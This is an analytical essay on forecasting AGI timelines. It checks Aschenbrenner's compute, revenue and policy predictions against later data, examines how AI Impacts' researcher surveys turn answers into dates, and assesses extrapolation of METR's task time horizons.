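Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result by the same factor each year. Together, these make "effective compute" grow by a full order of magnitude, or tenfold, a year. He bases the algorithmic rate on progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2021 and on an Epoch AI estimate for language models, which he acknowledges is less certain.

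| Gain, in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| **Effective compute** | **4.5–6** | **3–6, best guess about 5** |

He describes the second period as four years, which at tenfold a year would give four orders of magnitude, not his best guess of five. The guess makes more sense if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, because the end of 2027 is a little over five years later.

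Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, better post-training or more time to think. Unhobbling raised GPT-4's score on one set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, from 5 percent for the base model to nearly 40 percent. Models in 2024 could think usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes, and he asked what would happen if they could think for months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play can replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, thinking 10,000 times longer would be worth about three orders of magnitude more computing in training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

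Finally, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasons that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He expects unhobbling to turn it from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker".

This is the weakest part of the argument. The computing figures estimate something measurable, but the school grades are impressions, and the next 100,000-fold increase may not add as much ability as the last one. At the low end of his range, the second jump would also be only half to two-thirds the size of the first.

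Aschenbrenner says that the error bars are large and that a shortage of training data could stall progress. He also argues that companies can't keep raising their spending this fast beyond the early 2030s, after which effective compute will grow several times more slowly. If AGI hasn't arrived within five to ten years, he thinks it may be a long way off. On this argument, missing the 2027 date would be a minor mark against his forecast, but if AGI still hadn't arrived by 2034, that would be a reason to move the date back by decades.

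If Aschenbrenner's forecast of automated AI researchers comes true, he expects companies to run the equivalent of 100 million of them and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Nobody can check this prediction until automated researchers exist.

### Computing power, money and electricity

Edison (2026), in a scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness*, rates three of the essay's predictions as on track in June 2026, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which covers events up to May, finds substantial support for the technical forecasts and little for the political ones. The two agree on much, but Edison used an AI model to gather evidence and drew on two earlier evaluations, so not everything in the scorecard was checked independently.

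Both are most favourable about investment, and later figures support them.

| Forecast | His figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest training cluster, 2026 | about 1 GW | 0.95 GW (September 2026) |
| World investment in AI, 2026 | about $500bn | $725bn of capex planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| Nvidia's revenue, 2025 | over $200bn | about $187bn a year by mid-2025, and rising |

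The cluster figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, which was then the largest AI data centre operating and may not use all its power for training. The same trend implies a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a combined power of 1.9 gigawatts, about a fifth of that, so the 2028 forecast will be much harder to meet.

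The Nvidia figure comes from Fortune's report that revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier. Revenue in the quarter to July 2025 was therefore about $47 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast was much closer than those of the analysts he mocked, who in 2024 expected $120–130 billion for the whole of 2025.

Edison's "on track" rating for effective compute is less convincing. It relies on a June 2025 audit that found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. Aschenbrenner predicted that computing power would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so a model could be a year behind and still count as support.

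He also predicted that electricity would be harder to get than chips, and that American developers would have to use natural gas. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits both predictions, citing ten gas plants that Meta ordered for its Hyperion data centre and more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in development nationwide. He thought developers could build a large gas plant in about two years, but the scorecard reports waits of up to six years for the biggest turbines. Epoch AI found that chip packaging and memory caused the longest delays in 2025, which also complicates his claim about electricity, although he had named packaging and memory as near-term bottlenecks.

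### What the models can do

The essay predicts that AI will "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. Edison rates this as on track, partly because GPT-5.4 scored about 83 percent on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) agrees that AI outpaces graduates on homework and exams but considers the broader claim ambiguous. It quotes a version of the prediction that says "many college graduates", which is an easier standard to meet. Edison will change the grade to wrong if models at the end of 2026 still can't complete most entry-level office tasks without a person correcting the work.

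Aschenbrenner was clearly right about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best model scored about 60 percent when he wrote, and he expected models to master the benchmark within another generation or two. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3 percent, compared with about 80 percent for people with doctorates in the relevant subjects.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also credits him with foreseeing models that think for longer before answering, which it says did not yet exist. OpenAI released o1 only after his essay came out, but it already had the capability behind the model while Aschenbrenner worked there. He may have inferred it from published research on games, as the scorecard suggests, or heard about it from a colleague. His correct prediction is evidence for trend extrapolation in the first case and for insider contact in the second.

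His main forecast, an AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, remains open in December 2026. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Edison will grade the forecast by 1 January 2028 and has not yet decided what share of the work AI must have automated.

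*Retrospective Book Review* asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if AGI arrived on time mainly through unhobbling. His date would be right, and he did say that unhobbling mattered. But that outcome would be a poor reason to trust his count of orders of magnitude, which leaves unhobbling out.

### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue run rate doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner assumed that revenue would keep doubling every six months and concluded that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft could earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He called the extrapolation very naive, and his figure is also slightly too high for that growth rate. The $10 billion he expected in early 2025 would double three times by mid-2026, to $80 billion. OpenAI's $2 billion would reach $100 billion only in December 2026.

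Edison judged revenue to be well behind schedule. The most generous estimate for any company was $60 billion in March, and OpenAI was at just over $25 billion in the spring. Since then the trend has looked much better. It implies about $75 billion for OpenAI in late September, and Axios' unnamed sources put the company near $70 billion. However, The Business Times had reported only a little over $40 billion in mid-August, when the trend implied $64 billion. Depending on which report is right, OpenAI was either almost on trend or about four months behind it.

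The forecast as he wrote it still missed. It was about the established technology companies, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that Google hadn't reached $100 billion by May. He also expected companies worth $10 trillion by 2025 or 2026. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May 2026.

### Open models, government and China

The only prediction Edison marked "wrong" was that open models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard puts DeepSeek V4, an open-weight Chinese model, three to six months behind the best closed models. A commenter replied that open models were still far behind, and that investors clearly believed companies with closed models had an advantage.

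They disagree partly because the essay's wording is milder than the claim Edison graded. Aschenbrenner wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing", which allows for a lasting gap. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026, when the closed Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The gap is substantial, but open models have hardly faded. Edison chose the stronger reading because the essay's plan to keep AI from rivals by guarding company secrets depends on it.

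The essay also predicts that the American government will start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Edison counts this forecast as open because the deadline hasn't passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* emphasises that policy has moved the other way, noting that the Trump administration scrapped a rule in May 2025 that limited chip exports and announced in December that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25 percent levy. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and falls far short of the merged national project the essay describes. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", so the forecast could still come true.

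Anyone scoring Aschenbrenner's predictions has to decide which of his statements count as forecasts. He warned against building AI data centres in the Gulf, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* treats the later chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as a success for him. But he also expected the US government to treat AI as a national security matter, and it approved the deals, so they could just as reasonably count against him.

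Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese developers would obtain leading methods, but he expected them to steal the secrets. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that DeepSeek worked from published papers and reverse engineering. The theft forecast may never be resolved, because successful thieves would have good reason to hide what they did. His forecast of an "all-out race" with the Chinese Communist Party is also unresolved, although the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

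### The fund

The firm, Situational Awareness LP, has grown quickly. Fortune reported more than $1.5 billion under management in October 2025, and Fortune (2026) called the firm a multibillion-dollar hedge fund in March. According to the newsletter article *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet*, the firm's regulatory filings listed $5.52 billion of American holdings in February 2026 and $13.68 billion in May.

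None of these figures measures the fund's return, because a fund also grows when investors add money. The filings, known as 13Fs, don't measure its assets either, because they count an option at the full value of the shares it covers and leave out cash and short sales. If a fund pays $50 million for the right to sell $1 billion of shares at today's price, its reported total rises by $1 billion, even though it has bet that the shares will fall.

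*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the investments he described publicly have mostly done well, with gains in chips and power. Even an excellent return would be little evidence about AGI. Suppose one investor buys Nvidia because she expects AGI in 2027, and another because he thinks companies will keep building data centres even if AGI never comes. Both make the same profit, so a good return is evidence for the belief they share, that companies will keep building data centres. It also suggests that Aschenbrenner understood future spending better than the market did.

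His bet on interest rates came closer to testing the larger claim, since explosive growth should raise rates under standard theory. In the Patel interview he described a "big bond short" that would pay off if real interest rates rose above 10 percent. Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5 percent in their data. If the real yield on a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2 to 10 percent, its price would fall by 53 percent, so the potential profit was large. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts ten-year real yields at 2.0–2.4 percent in May 2026, barely higher than in mid-2024. He had presented the trade as a long shot that would lose money while he waited, so two years of losses don't refute him, but bond yields so far don't support this part of his forecast.

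### Where the hits and misses came from

Aschenbrenner based his best forecasts on both trend lines and spending plans, and it is hard to separate their contributions. He predicted the one-gigawatt cluster by extending the trend in computing power, but that trend could continue only if companies had already begun to look for sites and electricity, and he knew they had. He also cited the chip maker AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which was close to his own numbers.

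Aschenbrenner's insider information was right about the general direction but unreliable on details. He repeated a report that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate for 2028. The Stargate project that OpenAI later announced had other partners and a headline figure of $500 billion. He also passed on a rumour about a huge cluster in Kuwait, but the large Gulf project under construction in 2026 was in the United Arab Emirates.

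Aschenbrenner's knowledge of secrecy at the leading companies may even have misled him about open models. The companies had stopped publishing their best methods, but he could infer little from that about how quickly outsiders would rediscover them.

The forecasts about government rested mainly on an analogy with the Manhattan Project rather than on any of these kinds of evidence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that his method suits regular processes such as growth in computing power, and fails where elections and alliances decide the outcome. That is plausible, but the conclusion came after the results were known, and some of the political deadlines are still two years away.

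His successes also overlap. If companies roughly double their spending on AI every year, bigger clusters, higher Nvidia revenue and more demand for gas all follow, so these are closer to one correct forecast than to three or four. People also remember the essay because so much of it came true, and they less often go back to check equally confident essays that turned out wrong.

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but didn't give a probability. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, reading the phrase as 70 percent gives him a Brier penalty of 0.49, while reading it as 20 percent gives him 0.04.

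## Surveys of AI researchers

Aschenbrenner did not say what probability he meant by "strikingly plausible". AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking them for explicit probabilities and dates. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the latest.

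AI Impacts calculates these dates from thousands of short answers, and both the calculation and the wording of the questions affect the result.

### From a questionnaire to a date

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 (21 percent) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15 percent. The organisers paid respondents and sent many reminders to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions about AI.

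Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. In 2023 the survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, but each person considered only four, so each task received about 250 answers. Half of the respondents, also chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

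Either way, a respondent gives three points rather than a full forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve from the gamma family to each person's three points. Each curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 percent, and two numbers determine its speed and shape.

The fitted curve matters most for people who think HLMI is far away. Suppose one respondent puts the chance at 7 percent within 10 years, 13 percent within 20 and 30 percent within 50, and another says 2, 7 and 30 percent. Neither has said when the chance reaches 50 percent, but gamma curves fitted to their answers put that point 97 years away for the first respondent and 76 for the second. The person who was more doubtful about the next 20 years gets the earlier date because a curve that starts lower has to climb faster to reach 30 percent.

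Grace and colleagues then average everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Other ways of pooling can give very different dates. Suppose five researchers think the probability will reach 50 percent after 5, 10, 15, 100 and 200 years, and each thinks the chance is the same every year (the simplest gamma curve).

| Pooling method | Years until an even chance |
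|---|---|
| Take the middle person's date | 15 |
| Average the five curves, as AI Impacts does | 20 |
| Multiply the five dates and take the fifth root | 27 |
| Average the five dates | 66 |

If these researchers had answered in 2023, the headline could have been anything from 2038 to 2089.

Averaging the curves also gives a small group a lot of influence over the early years. In this example the pooled chance reaches 10 percent after two years, and half of that comes from the one person who said 5. The 2023 respondents' pooled chance of HLMI by 2027 was also 10 percent, which could mean that most of them saw a small chance or that a minority thought it quite likely.

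Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and pooling both require judgement calls. Even published dates for the same survey differ slightly, so the exact year means little. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 for that year's survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

### The dates since 2016

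AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance.

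| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task (HLMI) | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two rows are mainly of historical interest, because those respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. The answers in the last row were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so no respondent in the table had seen the models of 2025 or 2026 when they answered.

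The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. The obvious cause of the jump is that respondents had seen ChatGPT and the models that followed it. AI Impacts also added four venues in 2023, but researchers from those venues held much the same views as those from the original two, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

Researchers' forecasts have not always moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Nor are forecasts in the early 2040s new. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a median of 2040 to 2050 from a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, although the two surveys asked different people, so their results aren't strictly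 comparable.

### What the wording does

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should also be able to do every job better. Yet the respondents expected machines to do every task better in 2047 and every job better in 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

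Sarma and colleagues say the occupations date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have thought about deployment, but AI Impacts instructed them in both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily lead someone to give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the answers.

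Respondents also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extending progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for all occupations, which is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously. But respondents were judging only their own fields, and HLMI requires every field to reach human level.

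Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, those who were given a probability and asked for the year put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away, in 2057. That difference is larger than the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

These effects make the forecast dates unreliable, but they do less damage to comparisons over time. If one form of the question always produces later dates, a survey that repeats both forms in the same proportions can still show whether opinion has moved. The shift in 2023 was real, because even the half of respondents with later forecasts expected HLMI sooner than the combined sample had in 2022 (34 years compared with 37).

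The blogger thezvi objects in *AI Impacts Survey* that many of the 2023 answers contradict each other. For example, the median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI, while he thinks it would be vastly better as soon as HLMI arrived. But a machine can be better at everything without being *vastly* better, so this example isn't quite a contradiction. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is harder to defend.

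### How the dated milestones turned out

Only the short-range predictions can be checked so far. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Both dates look about right or slightly late. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essay questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the 2016 predictions and thought the panel had done well. A forecaster who had trusted the panel would have been less surprised by ChatGPT than most people were.

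The whole list is difficult to grade because AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab has tried. Early arrivals also aren't always forecasting successes, because the dates are when the panel gave each task an even chance of being feasible. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive late.

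The 2022 panel did worse, and on some tasks its forecasts were wrong before they were published. The combined forecast put both writing simple Python code from a specification and examples and winning the World Series of Poker in the future. GitHub's Copilot, which wrote short Python functions from a description, went on general sale in June 2022, the month the survey opened, after a year of previews. In poker, Libratus had beaten professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat them at six-player tables in 2019, although neither program entered the tournament.

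The method partly explains this. People answer in years from now, and a gamma curve starts at zero today, so the calculation can't produce a date in the past. If most respondents think AI can already do something and a few think it needs another ten years, the combined date still falls slightly in the future. AI Impacts also kept every old task on the list, whether or not AI had already done it.

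This probably also explains some of the changes since 2016. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later. If the 2016 panel had expected a task in 2020, the 2022 forecast could only be later. But the 2016 panel had expected some of the other tasks well after 2022, and for those the 2022 respondents seem to have been slow to notice how far AI had come. After ChatGPT, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later.

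Mathematics may be an even clearer example of a wrong forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts added a question about solving the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a $1 million reward. This was one of only six tasks that respondents thought would probably take more than ten years. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving a major open problem was about 2054, though this figure is unconfirmed. If respondents thought the chance was the same every year, that date implies only about a 3 percent chance of success by May 2026.

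OpenAI's verified disproof of Erdős's geometry conjecture came that month, and whether it counts depends on what "major" means. The company's October manuscripts don't settle the question, because many still need independent checking. Solving a Millennium problem would be a stricter test, but the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding the prize, so no solution announced in 2026 can win before 2028.

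### Earlier predictions

Older predictions, by contrast, usually expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another AI researcher, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

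Most AI researchers may never have shared the optimism of the famous predictions of the 1960s. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and that the majority thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. It had not arrived 50 years later, so they were right at least about that, though "not for a long time" was an easy forecast.

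Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates closely resembled those of non-experts. A prediction of about twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to hold its author to it soon.

The latest HLMI date, 2042, is therefore somewhat suspect, since it was 18 years away when people answered. But a habit of saying "twenty years" would keep the date about the same number of years away in every survey. In the AI Impacts surveys, the gap fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37, 24 and then 18, more than three times as fast as the passage of time alone would have reduced it. Habit doesn't explain that fall, although excitement about chatbots might explain part of it.

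These errors don't suggest a simple correction. Someone who added decades to every forecast because Simon's and Minsky's came too early would have done badly on the milestones of the 2020s.

### Who answers, and how carefully

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI. The respondents' dates for tasks and occupations support this criticism, because a practised forecaster would probably have noticed that one event almost implies the other.

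Respondents also answer quickly. AI Impacts estimates that they take about 15 minutes to give three numbers for each of four tasks and answer questions about risk and about either HLMI or jobs. More time might help, but the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had months to think and still greatly underestimated spending on AI training.

The most common complaint about these surveys is that respondents select themselves. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the invitation and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction or similar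 disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

That is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. The best evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, contrary to what critics might expect. But AI Impacts can compare respondents with non-respondents only on traits it can look up, which don't include their opinions.

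A 10 percent response rate is common for a survey this large, but that only means other large surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys that would predict roughly that rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

The choice of conferences causes a different bias. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the people it surveys, so company researchers are probably underrepresented. Including more of them would add private knowledge, but also the optimism that may have led them to join.

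AI Impacts calls the survey answers "rough estimates" but defends their use. It argues that governments will act on somebody's guess about the future anyway, so knowing what thousands of relatively well-informed people think is better than relying on one adviser's unstated assumptions. The surveys also correct false claims about what researchers believe, such as the claim that only a few insiders fear catastrophe. Of those who answered in 2024, 51 percent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

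On this defence, the spread of answers is more useful than the median, and it is very wide. The margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 only because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but individuals disagree as much as ever. A government that planned for 2047 because it was the median would ignore the many respondents who expected HLMI in the 2030s and the many who expected it after 2060.

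The surveys also show how opinion changes, but each one mostly samples new volunteers, so differences between surveys may partly reflect who answered. Surveying the same people again, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), can show whether individuals changed their minds.

More recent polls of researchers are smaller and use other definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. It found that 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker,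 so the poll can't show how far the 2042 date has moved since December 2024.

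## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

A forecaster who distrusts both insiders and surveys can extrapolate from past measurements. This takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule of this kind. But forecasters who do this can get very different answers, because they have to choose what to measure, which years to include and what shape of curve to draw.

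### Inputs, scores and time horizons

Aschenbrenner mainly extrapolated inputs such as computing power, so he had to guess what the resulting models could do. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they can't exceed 100 percent, so a straight line drawn through them soon predicts scores above that limit.

Scores on a hard benchmark tend to follow an S-curve. They stay near zero for a while, climb quickly through the middle and then rise slowly towards the top. Forecasters straighten the curve by converting scores into odds, the number of successes per failure. A score of 20 percent means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25. Going from 2 to 4 percent is then about as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds (from 0.020 to 0.042 and from 0.11 to 0.25).

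Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 10 percent and the odds double every six months.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Score | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 88% |

A straight line through the first two scores would reach only 59 percent after three years. The odds keep doubling at the same rate throughout, but near the end the gain shrinks from 17 points per half-year to 10, which looks like a slowdown.

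Odds don't help when a benchmark becomes too easy and has to be replaced by a harder one, because nobody can tell how 90 percent on the old test compares with 15 percent on the new one. Time horizons avoid this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs for each.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR started with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs each model on each task several times and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

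METR fits a curve to these results for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. This is the S-curve again, because each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number.

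METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The human is also more like a new hire than an experienced employee, because the tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project. The model's chance of success varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

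### One forecast with three doubling times

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives it a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes. To project this forward, a forecaster needs a doubling time. If horizons double every T months, the horizon after 13 months is 60 minutes × 2^(13/T).

In METR's data starting in 2019, the doubling time T was 196 days (which METR rounds to seven months), but it was 131 days in the data starting in 2023 and 89 days in the data starting in 2024. The table projects Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and to about the time of GPT-6 Astra's release.

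| Doubling time | After 13 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.6 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 4 months | 9.5 hours | 23 hours |
| 89 days | 22 hours | 71 hours |
| METR's result | at least 16 hours | about a work week |

Only the doubling time differs in each row's calculation, so the choice of data window decided the forecast. A forecast based on the whole record, which usually seems the more careful choice, would have been too low by a factor of at least four in the first case and about seven in the second.

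The 89-day rate succeeded partly because of hindsight. METR calculated it in January 2026 from models that included Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2025 METR had found a seven-month doubling time and suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. A careful forecaster then might have predicted 4 to 10 hours, which would still have been too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had more data and still guessed low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR reported week-long tasks,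 which are at about her 80th percentile if a work week is 40 hours.

### How far to trust the measurements

METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using, so it gave Mythos Preview only a lower bound. An interval with the same proportions around 16 hours would include the forecasts of 9.5 and 22 hours, but not the one of 3.6 hours.

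METR also changed its method after it measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes and before it measured Mythos Preview's. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in the old calculation, which penalised steep curves. METR fixed it in early March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Under the old method, Mythos Preview's lower bound might have been as high as 20 hours, which is closer to the fastest forecast. This change is small compared with the sixfold difference between the slowest and fastest forecasts.

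Other errors can be larger without affecting the trend much. If everyone METR hired worked at half the speed of a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several such errors and found that they could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by no more than 10 percent. The one possible exception, which can't be checked with METR's published data, is if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower.

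The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, because leading models started that year at about 4 minutes, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed fast after they passed 30 minutes.

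### How forecast errors grow

The economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), worked out how quickly a trend forecast becomes unreliable, and tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies. They treat progress as a steady rate plus a random shock in each period. If a forecaster has m past periods of data and looks τ periods ahead, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

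τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from estimating the rate from limited data. If the estimate is slightly too high, the forecast is a little further off every year, so this part of the error eventually dominates.

The table shows how far off a typical forecast would be if a typical yearly shock multiplied or divided a model's horizon by 1.5.

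| Years of past data | Two years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 6 |
| 2 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 23 |

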